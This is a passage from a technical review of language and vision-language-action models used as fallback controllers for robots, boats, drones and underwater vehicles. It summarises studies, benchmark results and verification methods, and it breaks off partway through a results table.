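The team tested 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 40 harbour scenes. For each scene, at least 11 people marked the options they found acceptable, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them agreed. GPT-5 with low reasoning did best. Using the majority of three answers, it made an acceptable choice in 68% of scenes, against 45% for always holding position and 50% for always keeping as far right as the paths allowed.

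With 40 scenes, the 95% intervals are wide, at 52% to 80% for GPT-5 and 35% to 65% for keeping to starboard. GPT-5's 68% is probably also a little too high, because the team picked the best of 21 settings using the same scenes. Only six of the 21 settings beat the starboard rule.

The results also vary a great deal by type of scene. Each type had ten scenes, and the table gives the number of acceptable choices:

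| Scene | GPT-5, low reasoning | Hold position | Keep to starboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diver's flag | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Fire | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Warning sign | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| All | 27 | 18 | 20 |

The flags and the people in the water were real, but an image generator had added the fires and signs to real harbour photographs. GPT-5's whole advantage over the starboard rule came from the edited scenes, where the hazards were large and explicit. On the real hazards, the rule made 14 acceptable choices and GPT-5 made 11. That difference could easily be chance, and people rarely considered the starboard path the best one. Still, an engineer would have little reason to prefer GPT-5 to the rule for a harbour full of divers. GPT-5's strength is that it did tolerably well on all four hazard types, whereas each rule failed badly on at least one.

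For the ten fire scenes, the team also simulated where the boat would go at one knot. After 60 seconds, GPT-5's choices had taken it 3.5 metres farther from the fire on average, while keeping to starboard had taken it 2.9 metres closer. Results for GPT-5's choices ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther away. After the first ten seconds, the boat was on average 0.3 metres closer to the fire than if it had stayed put.

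The team also ran the system five times on a real five-metre boat, using a buoy with a diver's flag. A person raised the alert by hand, so these runs did not test the detector. GPT-5 with medium reasoning took about 30 seconds to choose a path. The boat began to follow it, and then an operator on shore took over and brought the boat to the dock.

Everything worked, but 30 seconds is a long time for a manoeuvre meant to cover the gap before a human takes over, because an alert operator might be in control before the model answered. Several operators were also unsure whether the boat was already acting or only suggesting an action. Christensen and colleagues recommend using a model that answers in under 10 seconds by default and keeping slower ones for when there is more time.

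### Describing a hazard and choosing a path

The models were better at describing the scenes than at choosing a path. Another language model graded their descriptions from 0 to 1 on whether they identified the hazard, explained why it mattered and suggested a suitable action. The best average was 0.87. With the best setting, however, the model made an acceptable choice in only 68% of scenes and one of the humans' favourite choices in 48%. The size of this gap means little because a grade and a success rate are different measures, but the results for individual models show that the gap is real.

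GPT-4.1 is the clearest example of a model that described scenes well but chose poorly. Its descriptions scored 0.83, close to the best, but its choices were acceptable in only 45% of scenes. In all four types of scene, its results match those of always holding position, which suggests that it nearly always did so, whatever it had recognised. The prompt told the models to hold position when uncertain, and the software defaulted to holding position when three answers disagreed. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 wrote slightly better descriptions with high reasoning than with low reasoning, but with high reasoning it made acceptable choices in only 55% of scenes.

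This is partly because a description can be right without being precise. "Keep well clear of the flag" is good advice for any boat near a diver, but it fits several paths. To choose path 11, the model has to work out where the flag is relative to 15 numbered lines, how far from it each line passes, allowing for the picture's perspective, and where divers might be under water. The description alone doesn't show whether the model could do this.

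The model can also give good advice without recognizing the hazard. Small, faint cues caused most of the poor descriptions. Among the descriptions of diver's flags, 64% scored in the lowest quarter of all descriptions, compared with 1% for fires. Some of the poor flag descriptions still recommended slowing down and keeping clear, although the model had missed the flag or mistaken it for an ordinary buoy. An operator who read such advice might reasonably assume that the model had understood the scene.

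The prompt also affected the results. When the team told GPT-5 with low reasoning to prefer a moving option whenever one looked safe, the share of its choices that were acceptable fell from 68% to 59%. A designer who prompts the model to keep the boat moving more often may therefore get worse choices.

A better model would not fix every case, because sometimes the right manoeuvre is not among the options. Semantic Lookout's boat has one forward-facing camera, and all the numbered paths the model can choose from lead forwards. If a fire breaks out ahead in a narrow channel, the sensible response may be to back away, but the model cannot choose that.

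## What changes when the model writes the plan itself?

A model that picks from a prepared list cannot choose a manoeuvre that isn't on it, such as backing away from a fire in a narrow channel. Designers can remove that limit by letting the model write some or all of the plan, such as a landing site, some waypoints or a complete mission. Conventional software then has to check a plan that no engineer has seen.

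### Landing sites and danger zones

In FORTRESS, the drone system from Ganai and colleagues, models propose where the drone could go and what it should avoid, and a conventional planner works out the route. The slow models run during normal flight, before anything has gone wrong. The system has three modules:

1. A VLM marks possible landing spots in the camera image. The software uses depth data to convert them into positions, then stores them. One query took 5.8 seconds on the test drone.
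2. A reasoning model lists general dangers for the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature". The software turns each one into an embedding, so that it can later compare the danger with what the drone's object detector sees.
3. After an alarm, the planner looks for a path to a stored site that the drone can fly without entering a danger zone. If it finds none, it tries another site.

A cost function marks the zones for each danger:

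θ(x) = Δ − d(x)

Here d(x) measures how much a description of the objects near point x differs in meaning from the name of the danger. It equals 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The point counts as dangerous if θ(x) is above zero, which happens when d(x) is below the threshold Δ.

The software sets Δ using descriptions of scenes the robot can handle safely, so that only a small share of them, say 5%, count as dangerous. Suppose 95% of the safe descriptions are at least 0.30 from "high temperature", which makes Δ 0.30. A roof with flames on it, at a distance of 0.18, scores 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 and becomes a danger zone. A roof garden at 0.41 scores −0.11 and stays available. The planner rates each path by its highest score at any point, across all the dangers and ordinary collisions, and looks for the path with the lowest rating. It accepts that path only if the rating is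 zero or less.

This method needs only safe scenes and the names of some dangers, not examples of accidents. In a room under construction, it treated a person and a ladder as harmless separately, but flagged a person standing on a ladder as a possible worker injury. However, false alarms can add up across dangers, so with ten dangers and a 5% false-alarm limit for each, the software could reject up to half of the safe scenes.

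Ganai and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous scenes and the share of safe scenes that the software classified correctly. The best embedding model for each test scored 97% on descriptions of boat scenes, 90% on road scenes, and 90% on data from a real walking robot. A different model was best in each test, and the one that scored 97% on boats missed 41% of the dangerous scenes in the walking robot's data.

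The team also asked reasoning models directly whether a scene was safe. OpenAI's o4-mini took 2.7 seconds, compared with about 11 milliseconds for the embedding method. On the walking robot's data, o4-mini caught every dangerous scene, while the best embedding model caught 82%. But o4-mini also rejected 30% of the safe scenes, compared with 2% for the embedding model. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to missing dangerous scenes and rejecting safe ones, so it favours the embeddings. For a drone choosing a roof to land on, landing in a fire is much worse than passing up a good site, so o4-mini might be the better choice when there is time to run it.

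In a simulated city, FORTRESS planned safe rooftop landings more than 90% of the time and failed only when every roof had something dangerous on it. A planner based on AESOP, given the same VLM-proposed sites, avoided collisions but flew close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. Another planner kept 4 metres away from every object, including harmless ones, and often found no route. In a test with a real drone and five model rooftops, FORTRESS avoided the burning roof and landed on a roof garden.

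The planner took 1.3 seconds on average after the alarm, and a drone flying at 2.5 m/s covers about 3 metres in that time. FORTRESS also lacks AESOP's guarantee that the stored sites stay within reach.

The drone provably stays out of the marked zones, provided its tracking error has a known limit. The planner enlarges each zone by more than that error and keeps consecutive waypoints close enough that the straight line between them cannot cut through the zone. For a zone with a 4-metre radius, a 0.5-metre margin and a tracking error of up to 0.2 metres, the waypoints must be less than 3.2 metres apart.

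The planner can therefore check for collisions, motions the drone cannot make, and every danger the software has marked. It can't check whether the marks are right, so the proof would still hold if the object detector missed flames on a roof. The zones also have a fixed radius, regardless of the wind.

### Newer models and landing sites

FORTRESS used models from 2024 and 2025. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five newer ones on choosing emergency landing sites for drones from aerial and satellite images. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cautious on the aerial images. People agreed with 97% of the sites it approved, but it rejected about half of the good ones. Grok-4.20 approved more of the good sites, but a quarter of all the sites it approved were unsuitable.

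The team then gave one of the models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, 200 sets of four candidate sites. It had to classify the best site in each set as suitable and the worst as unsuitable. It got both right in 67% or 68% of the sets, depending on the city, and got at least one backwards in 8% or 11%. Without map data about nearby places, such as schools and petrol stations, it got only 40% to 44% of the sets right. Even a good model needs information that the view from above doesn't provide, since a flat playground looks the same whether or not the school is open.

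Most of the errors involved subtle details, such as a note that a square was empty at 5 a.m. Hua and colleagues report that excluding 80 such cases lowers the share of backwards answers to 5%, which they see as a sign of reliability in typical conditions. But a fallback is meant for unusual conditions, so the figures that include those cases are more relevant here.

### Getting stuck robots moving

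A model can also write waypoints for robots that are safe but stuck. *Foundation Models to the Rescue* (Garg, Zhang et al., 2024) studies teams of robots that must stay within radio range of each other, so one robot stuck behind a wall can hold up the whole team. The robots' low-level controller uses a learned control barrier function to prevent collisions and keep the team connected.

The software calls a model when the robots' average speed drops below a threshold while they are still far from their goals. The model receives the robots' positions and the obstacles they have detected. It picks one robot as leader and gives it a few waypoints, and the other robots line up behind the leader. After 100 time steps, the team returns to normal control. In teams of ten or more, a simple rule picks the leader and the model supplies only the waypoints.

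The low-level controller alone got stuck in every test layout. With random leaders and waypoints, fewer than half of the robots reached their goals. Most of the models did better, and in large mazes most also beat A*, a standard shortest-path search.

The result against A* is surprising, because A* always finds a route on its grid if the known map contains one. The measure was how many robots arrived within a fixed number of steps, so the difference may partly reflect how easily the team could follow the waypoints. Garg and colleagues also argue that the team can never stay deadlocked, but their proof shows only that some robot can always move, not that the robots will arrive.

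In this design, the low-level controller keeps the robots apart while they follow the plan, but nothing rejects a bad plan. A poor waypoint should only waste time, provided that a neural network has learned a barrier function valid everywhere the robots go. Training does not ensure this.

### A model against hand-written rules

Unlike Garg and colleagues, Ceder and colleagues compared a language model with recovery rules written by an engineer, using their simulated warehouse. Every two seconds, the software produces a report of about 40 measurements, such as how long the robot has been standing still and what is blocking its route. GPT-6 Luna, with its reasoning switched off, reads the report and chooses whether the robot should replan, wait, turn to face its route, resume the route, call a human or carry on. The choice changes only the path that the MPC tries to follow.

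The team also used the model's answers to build a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that an engineer can read. They tested each arrangement on 20 new layouts in which the MPC alone gets stuck. An outcome counted as correct if the robot reached its goal, or called a human when there was no way through.

| What selects the recovery | Correct outcomes, of 20 | Model calls per layout |
| --- | --- | --- |
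| Nothing (MPC alone) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, asked every time | 16.3 | about 25 |
| Hand-written rules | 18 | 0 |
| Decision tree built from the model's answers | 18.3 | 0 |

The results for the model and the tree are averages of three runs. The model scored 16, 15 and 18, and the tree scored 18, 19 and 18. The tree effectively tied with the hand-written rules, beating them by one layout in one run. On 100 further layouts, three versions of the tree got 96, 92 and 96 right, and the hand-written rules got 95.

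The tree did reach the goal in about 10% less time than the rules, because it had learned to replan as soon as it detected a blocked route instead of waiting for the robot to stop. An engineer who noticed this could add early replanning to the rules.

Keeping the MPC in charge did not prevent every crash, even though the MPC treats obstacles as hard limits. One of the model's 60 runs ended in a collision. The hand-written rules also had one collision, in 200 training layouts, so the model was not necessarily the cause.

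The simulation also makes recovery easier than it would be for a real robot. When the simulated robot replans, it gets a full map that includes the obstacle missing from the first map. A robot in a real warehouse would first have to see enough of the pallets to plan a way around them.

The software adds rules to the tree as the robot works. It sorts each measurement into coarse categories, such as whether a fixed or a moving obstacle is blocking the route. When no trusted rule fits a report, it queries the model and saves the answer as a new rule. If the model later gives a different answer to a report that the rule covers, the software splits the rule at the first category in which the two reports differ. A rule counts as trusted only after the model has confirmed it in two separate runs.

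Over 200 training layouts, the software asked the model only 73 to 81 questions in total. The finished tree had about 30 rules and answered in microseconds, while the model's advice took effect about 1.6 seconds after the report. This delay may be one reason the tree did better than the model it learned from. Another is that the software had removed some of the model's bad advice.

### Was the recovery needed?

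To find the bad advice, the software uses counterfactual replay. After each training run, it goes back to a point where the robot used a recovery, reruns the simulation from the recording with "carry on" in its place, and compares the two endings:

- The recovery was needed if the robot now fails, or arrives more than 10 steps later.
- It was unnecessary if the robot arrives at about the same time.
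- It was harmful if the robot arrives more than 10 steps sooner, or succeeds where it originally failed.
- The result is unclear if the robot fails both times.

The software retires a rule after ten of its recoveries turn out to be unnecessary or harmful, as long as hardly any were needed.

When a pedestrian was on the route, the model told the robot to wait. The pedestrian walked on, the robot started moving again, and a simple measure of progress scored the advice as a success nearly every time. Replays showed that the pedestrian would usually have cleared the route anyway. In all three training sequences, the software retired the waiting rule after the sixth layout.

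Without the replays, the tree kept the rule and waited about 500 times in 200 layouts, compared with 148 times for the hand-written rules. In some layouts, the robot kept waiting for an obstacle that would never move, and ran out of time without calling a human. The learning system got 194 of the 200 training layouts right on average without the replays, and 198 with them.

The replays did not correct the model's advice. When the robot drove the same layout repeatedly, the model tended to give the same advice again after the software had retired the rule, even though the prompt included the rule's performance record. Even with replay, only 41% of the recoveries were needed, compared with 67% for the hand-written rules.

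Replay also requires a simulator that can reproduce the original run almost exactly. The simulated pedestrians behave the same way each time for a given layout. A real pedestrian might react differently to a robot that keeps approaching, so a replay based on a real recording would be less reliable. Ceder and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

The study supports using a language model to help write the fallback in advance, so that engineers can inspect and test it. It offers less for situations that are truly new. If no rule covers a report, the robot carries on under the finished tree, unless the designer keeps the model available for these cases. The model would then have to handle the hardest cases, with no past results to support its answers.

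### A new mission for a damaged vehicle

The model has more authority in SPAR, the simulation platform of Halba and colleagues, where it writes a complete mission for an underwater vehicle. The simulated fault is the forward shift in weight that pushed the real vehicle's nose down. The right response depends on whether the tail fin can still correct the pitch.

In Halba and colleagues' measurements, the fin could correct a shift of up to 24 millimetres at the cruising speed of 1.13 m/s and up to 40 millimetres at the descent speed of 1.45 m/s. These limits fit the rule that the fin's force grows with the square of speed, since 24 × (1.45/1.13)² is about 39.5.

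The next tests used the manageable 5-millimetre shift and a 50-millimetre shift. The larger shift is about twice the limit in cruise and 1.25 times the limit in descent, so the vehicle should drop its weight and float up.

The 480 trials covered four models, three versions of the prompt, two sizes of shift and two phases of the mission, with ten repeats of each combination. GPT-5.5 was the frontier model, and the other three were smaller local ones. Each model received the vehicle's recent measurements and some engineering reference material, then had to rank the possible causes, choose whether to continue or abort, and write a mission file the vehicle could run.

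A separate model graded the diagnoses, counting one as correct if its top three causes included the weight shift or something physically equivalent. GPT-5.5 was correct in 85% to 90% of trials, depending on the prompt. The best of the smaller models, nemotron-nano-12b-v2, was correct in 60% to 78%. GPT-5.5 put the true cause first in 75% of trials with the most detailed prompt, but in only 43% with the least detailed.

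Ordinary code graded the decisions against the physics of the fault. The table shows how often each model made the right one, with 30 trials behind each figure:

| Model | Small shift, cruise (continue) | Small shift, descent (continue) | Large shift, cruise (abort) | Large shift, descent (abort) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 90% | 100% | 33% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 53% | 27% | 93% | 80% |
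| nemotron-nano-12b-v2 | 3% | 7% | 97% | 83% |
| gemma4:12b | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

gemma4:12b always aborted, which was right in half of the trials. GPT-5.5 was right in 79%, but four in five of its errors were the more dangerous kind, continuing when it should have aborted. After the large shift in descent, GPT-5.5 chose to continue in 20 of the 30 trials, although the vehicle could no longer control its pitch. These figures cover one simulated fault, so they are weak evidence of how often such a fallback would fail in service.

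### Why a correct diagnosis was not enough

GPT-5.5 left the true cause out of its top three in 16 of its 120 trials but made the wrong decision in 25. So in at least nine trials, it listed the true cause and still made the wrong decision.

This can happen because the same diagnosis can call for different decisions. "The weight has moved forward" is the correct diagnosis for both shifts, but the vehicle should continue after one and abort after the other. To decide, the model has to work out how much control the fin has left.

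The descent makes this harder because the fault looks like a steeper version of normal behaviour. The large shift also exceeds the fin's limit by less than in cruise. This probably explains GPT-5.5's errors, but Halba and colleagues could not check because the interface did not show the model's reasoning.

The smaller models' written reasoning suggests that diagnosing and deciding are separate skills. Nemotron-nano-12b-v2 usually worked through the possible causes as instructed, but it seriously weighed the risks of continuing and aborting in only 15% of trials, and it aborted almost every time. Gpt-oss:20b weighed those risks in 90% of trials and made the best decisions of the three, although its top three causes included the true one in at most 28% of trials. It often assumed early on that a fin was broken, even though the measurements showed the fin following its commands, and its later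 calculations never tested that assumption.

Before the vehicle runs the new mission, the software checks that the mission file has valid syntax. The study also mentions a safety check, but describes only the syntax check. A file that tells the vehicle to hold its depth for another kilometre has valid syntax whether the weight has moved by 5 millimetres or 50. After a 50-millimetre shift, however, the vehicle cannot level off, so running that file would take it deeper.

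Halba and colleagues recommend having conventional software calculate how much control is left and check critical decisions. If the fin has reached the end of its travel and the nose is still too low, the software can detect that the vehicle has lost control of its pitch without identifying the cause. An engineer could therefore write the abort rule directly. The diagnosis would still be useful for deciding what to do after the vehicle is safe.

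### Checking where a plan could lead

When the model writes motion commands, software can work out where they might take the robot. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write speeds and turning rates for a small wheeled robot, three steps at a time. For each step, the software calculates a reachable set, a region containing every position the robot could be in, allowing for noise.

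If a reachable set touches an obstacle, the software adjusts the commands to move the set away. If it cannot find a safe adjustment in time, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. The method resembles Black-Box Simplex, but Hafez and colleagues calculate the sets from recorded driving data instead of an engineer's model of the robot. The check took 0.04 to 0.22 seconds, and the robot had no collisions in the tests.

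The guarantee assumes that obstacles do not move, that the robot senses all of them at once, and that it can always brake to a stop. It also assumes that the recorded data still describe how the robot moves. The team collected the data in an empty space with a working robot, so after damage or on a slippery floor, the true position could fall outside the calculated set.

The collision check also doesn't measure whether a plan is useful, since a robot that never moves would always pass. The team set a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s in the prompt to stop the model from answering with zero.

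*Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey by Du and Chan (2026), describes the model as a slow supervisor that sets targets for a fast controller. It writes the model's output as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. If the controller tolerates limited disturbances and δ is almost always small, the robot should stay close to its intended behaviour. This kind of analysis suits errors that can be small.

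Du and Chan present this as a template for future proofs, and consider the general lack of such proofs the central open problem in the field. The template works for small errors, such as a waypoint that is half a metre off. It's much less helpful for the underwater vehicle, because continuing when it should abort is a large error.

### Checking a plan against written rules

For plans made of named actions, software can check a list of requirements. In *SafePilot*, Xu, Liu and Kong (2026) do this in four steps:

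1. A person writes the requirements in ordinary language.
2. A language model translates them into formal logic.
3. A language model writes a plan, and a verifier checks all of it against the formulas.
4. If the plan breaks a requirement, the software explains which steps were wrong and why, and asks for a new plan. It gives up after a set number of attempts.

For the underwater vehicle, the requirement "never go below 250 metres" would become G(depth ≤ 250). The operator G means "at every step", and another operator, F, means "at some point". Xu and colleagues check the whole plan at once because steps that are each acceptable can still lead to a state from which the goal can't be reached.

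A plan can pass this check and still be wrong if the requirement was translated badly. If the language model wrote F instead of G, a plan that dived to 400 metres would pass as long as the vehicle was above 250 metres at some point. *As You Wish* (2026), on mission planning for farm robots, uses an independent model instead of a human reviewer for the check. That may catch a careless mistake, but two models can misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way.

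The verifier also needs a description of what each action does. If "hold at 200 metres" is described as keeping the vehicle at 200 metres, the verifier will approve the plan even though the damaged vehicle will sink past 250. The same problem arises for AI agents that use software tools. *Soteria* (2026), which verifies an agent's plan before the agent calls any tool, assumes that each tool behaves as described. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, adds that blocking unsafe actions one at a time may still leave the task as a whole unsafe.

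These assumptions are reasonable in normal operation, where engineers have had time to test each action. But the vehicle needs the model's plan after damage, when an action such as "hold depth" may no longer work as described.

### Checking whether a plan makes sense

A plan can also be a poor choice for the mission even if it satisfies every physical limit. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for drones that search for missing people. When a drone finds a possible clue, such as a pair of broken glasses, GPT-4o describes it, judges whether it is relevant and proposes areas to search next. The drone may be able to fly safely over all of them, but searching the wrong one wastes time the missing person may not have.

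A cognition envelope is an independent check on such a decision. Here it uses a map of where the person is likely to be. For each small patch of land, the software multiplies two numbers: how easily the person could have walked there in the time available, and how strongly features such as trails and shorelines tend to attract lost people. A separate check limits the time and battery power a search can use.

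The envelope accepts a proposed area if it ranks high enough on the map and scores close enough to the best area. It sends borderline cases to a human and rejects the rest. The thresholds are lower when no area on the map is clearly best.

The team tested this on invented clues in ten search scenarios. For clues in places the person could plausibly have reached, the envelope approved 53% of the proposed searches, sent 43% to a human and rejected 5%. For clues in remote places, it approved 26%, sent 30% to a human and rejected 44%. So it treats implausible plans more strictly, but these rates don't show how often an approved search was a good one.

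Those figures come from a version that ignored the new clue when it calculated the map. In the full version, the software first raises the probabilities around any clue GPT-4o considers relevant, and approvals increased. This adjustment is sensible because a real clue is evidence, but it makes the check less independent of GPT-4o. If GPT-4o mistook a stranger's hat for the missing boy's, the map would shift towards the hat, and the envelope would be more likely to approve a search there. GPT-4o rejected all ten irrelevant clues in the tests, but the examples given were easy, such as an old boot in a search for a three-year-old girl.

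The envelope works because Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues could draw on existing studies of how fast people walk over different terrain and where lost people tend to go. A similar check for the underwater vehicle could use the measured limits of its tail fin, and would have caught GPT-5.5's wrong decisions in the descent. Both checks rely on knowledge from before the emergency. Engineers would have no such knowledge about a hazard that nobody foresaw, yet that is where proponents expect a general model to help most.

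## How do vision-language-action models fail outside their training conditions?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) would have more control over the robot than a model that writes a plan, because it moves the robot directly. A safety filter could still keep the robot from hitting a wall, but other software would have no written plan to check. If a VLA served as the fallback, its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions would matter more than its skill in familiar ones.

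Most of the evidence comes from simulated robot arms doing household tasks. Several VLAs that succeed more than 90% of the time on a standard benchmark fail almost every time when researchers move the objects.

### Learning by imitation

Developers usually start with a vision-language model and train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing tasks correctly. Each recording pairs what the robot observed at each moment with the action it took. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise

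L = −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)

Here oₜ is the observation at time t, ℓ is the instruction, and aₜ is the demonstrated action. π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ) is the probability the model assigns to that action. The loss is low when the model would do what the demonstrator did.

The training loss does not measure whether the model relies on the right cues. If a soup can is always in the same corner of the table, a model that reaches for the can and one that reaches for that corner produce the same actions and the same loss. Similarly, if a scene always comes with the same task, the model can learn to infer the task from the image and ignore the instruction.

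Demonstrations also contain few mistakes. Landeg and Tambe (2026) point out in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* that a VLA has therefore seen few examples of how to recover from one. If it drops an object or knocks something over, it ends up in a situation its training data barely cover.

### When the objects move

LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for VLAs, does little to expose these shortcuts. Its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for slight changes in the objects' starting positions, which are often too small to see.

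Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, made larger changes, altering the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings, while keeping every task possible. They ran three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) 50 times on each task. All three had scored above 90% on standard LIBERO, but their success rates nearly collapsed when the positions or the tasks changed. With changed positions, π0.5 had the best result, succeeding 38% of the time on one suite of tasks where the other two models scored zero.

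A few simpler tests suggest that the models were replaying learned motions. The original task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket:

- When the team replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup.
- When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot.
- When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movement as before.

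In another test, the model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction.

This kind of failure would be hard to notice in a fallback because an arm reaching smoothly for an absent object produces no controller error or unusual joint reading. To catch the failure, software would have to check whether the object was there.

How far a VLA's success rate falls depends on how developers trained it. In *Harness VLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a differently fine-tuned version of π0.5 succeeded in 50.0% of runs under LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes. The original version succeeded in 11.0%. Near-zero scores are therefore not inevitable for VLAs, but a newer model does not necessarily avoid them. In *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints*, Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues (2026) found that MolmoAct2,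 a VLA from 2026 that scores 97.2% on standard LIBERO, averaged 18.6% across six of the changed settings.

### Which changes do the most damage

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, made one at a time. The table gives the average drop across all ten and the results for two of the stronger ones. Without any changes, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% and π0 scored 94.2%.

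| What changed | Average drop (points) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

The original OpenVLA scored only 76.5% on the unchanged tasks here, so not every test puts it above 90%.

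The sensitivity to starting pose is a particular problem for a fallback. The arm starts in a familiar position in the benchmark's standard tasks, but a fallback has to start wherever the nominal controller left the arm, perhaps halfway through a movement or pressed against something. Conventional software could first move the arm to a familiar pose, but only if the arm still works and has room to move.

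The camera result depends partly on hardware. Fei and colleagues moved only the external camera, and OpenVLA-OFT also has one on the robot's wrist. After the viewpoint changed, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7%, while a version without the wrist camera scored 16.8%. A second camera therefore helps if someone knocks the first one, but it would not help if smoke obscured both.

Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm. To test whether this meant that the models understand language well, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success rate hardly changed on one suite but fell sharply on the suite of longer tasks. When they instead named a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object.

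An instruction is also the obvious way for the rest of the robot's software to alert a VLA to an emergency. For example, a language model might detect a kitchen fire and send the instruction "move the bottle away from the flames", but a VLA that relies on the camera image rather than the instruction may carry on with its usual task in that kitchen.

### Where in a long task failures begin

*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a robot got before it failed, which a success rate doesn't show. It compared pairs of simulated runs that had the same kitchen, objects, instruction and random seed, and differed in only one condition. The software divided each task into two or three milestones, such as getting a pan into the sink, and recorded the first one the robot missed.

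The team considered 16 tasks and kept the four on which the VLA GR00T N1.5 succeeded in at least 12 of 20 unchanged runs. They then ran each task 20 times under each of 13 conditions, for a total of 1,040 runs. They left out two other VLAs, which succeeded in only one and two of 40 unchanged runs. The results therefore cover one model on tasks it was already fairly good at.

GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 73.8% of the unchanged runs. The table shows how many percentage points it lost after each change:

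| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dimmer light | 1.2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Outside camera turned by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | 0 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| Robot's base shifted by roughly 2, 5 or 10 cm and turned slightly | 7.5 | 15.0 | 26.3 |
| Blurred images | 18.8 | 51.3 | 73.8 |

Strong blur reduced the success rate to zero. A 10° camera turn had a weaker effect than a 6° turn, so a larger change isn't always worse. Designers therefore can't test only the largest expected change and assume that smaller ones are safe.

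In the matched pairs, turning the camera by up to 2° changed the outcome of 8 of the 80 runs. The success rate stayed the same because four successes became failures and four failures became successes. Wang and colleagues had checked that the model repeats its actions when nothing changes, so the turn probably caused these differences. One successful test run is therefore weak evidence that the same task will succeed with the camera a degree or two out of place.

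Stronger blur also made the robot fail earlier. Among runs that succeeded with clear images but failed with blur, the share that failed before the first milestone was 36.4% (8 of 22) with mild blur, 59.1% with medium blur, and 100% (59 of 59) with strong blur. The medium camera turn lowered the success rate by as much as mild blur did, but only 19.0% of its failures (4 of 21) came before the first milestone. With so few failures, this difference from mild blur could easily be chance.

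A fallback controller can do less harm by failing early than by failing late. A robot that never grasps a pan leaves the kitchen roughly as it was, but one that fails later may be holding the pan or have left the tap running, and whatever takes over next has to deal with that.

### A correct plan and the wrong motion

Some VLAs write a short plan before they move, but the arm may not follow it, so software that checks only the plan can miss the error. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the plan is to pick up the soup, but the arm picks up the cream cheese.

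In tests on familiar tasks, the model's written plans were always right, and most failures came from its movements. The training method helps explain the difference. It combines a text loss, which teaches the model to write the annotated plan, with an action loss, which teaches it to copy the demonstrated motion. Neither loss measures whether the motion achieves what the plan says.

An operator who read only the plan would therefore be falsely reassured. For example, a check on the text alone would approve "pick up the soup" just before the arm reached for the cream cheese. The written reasons that NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo produces could mislead an operator in the same way.

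Wu and colleagues instead check where the motion would lead:

1. The VLA writes the next step of its plan.
2. It generates several possible action sequences for that step.
3. The software simulates each sequence.
4. A separate vision-language model compares the simulated outcomes with the written step, and the robot carries out the best match.

This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. It did up to 15% better than earlier methods on tasks that combined learned behaviours in new ways.

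In these tests, the software predicted outcomes by running copies of the simulator the robot was working in, so its predictions were unusually accurate. A real robot would need a model of how it and the objects around it move. As with runtime assurance, damage to the robot could make that model wrong. The check also does not assess the plan itself, so it would help the robot carry out even a bad plan.

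### Recovering from a slip

A VLA that makes a mistake may still be able to finish the task if other software can return the robot to a situation like those the VLA was trained on.

*Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery method for a VLA that predicts an image of the near future and then generates actions to reach it. After a slip, the VLA's predictions become less reliable because the current image is unfamiliar. The model therefore generates images of 12 milestones before the task begins, while the scene still looks normal. When something goes wrong, a small trained network picks one of these images as the new target, so the robot may go back a step, retry the current one or skip ahead.

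The team tested this on LIBERO tasks, disrupting each run once by moving the gripper, moving an object or laying an object on its side. The VLA succeeded in 56.3% of runs alone and in 74.0% with the imagined milestones. However, the 74.0% was measured with recovery starting at the moment of the disruption. When the software had to detect the problem from the robot's own movements, success was 64.4%, so more than half of the gain was lost.

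Shin and colleagues also excluded failures the robot could not undo, such as physical damage or an object leaving the workspace. The milestones are predicted before the task begins, so they can guide the robot back to its original task but are less useful if the situation now calls for a different one.

Landeg and Tambe use a simpler recovery method. When a failure predictor similar to VLA-TuG raises an alarm, the software pauses the VLA, moves the arm back along its recent path, and lets the VLA try again. This resembles the scripted recovery in which a stuck mobile robot backs up before it replans.

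They tested it with three VLAs on LIBERO's suite of long tasks:

| VLA | Success alone | Success with backtracking | Reduction in failures |
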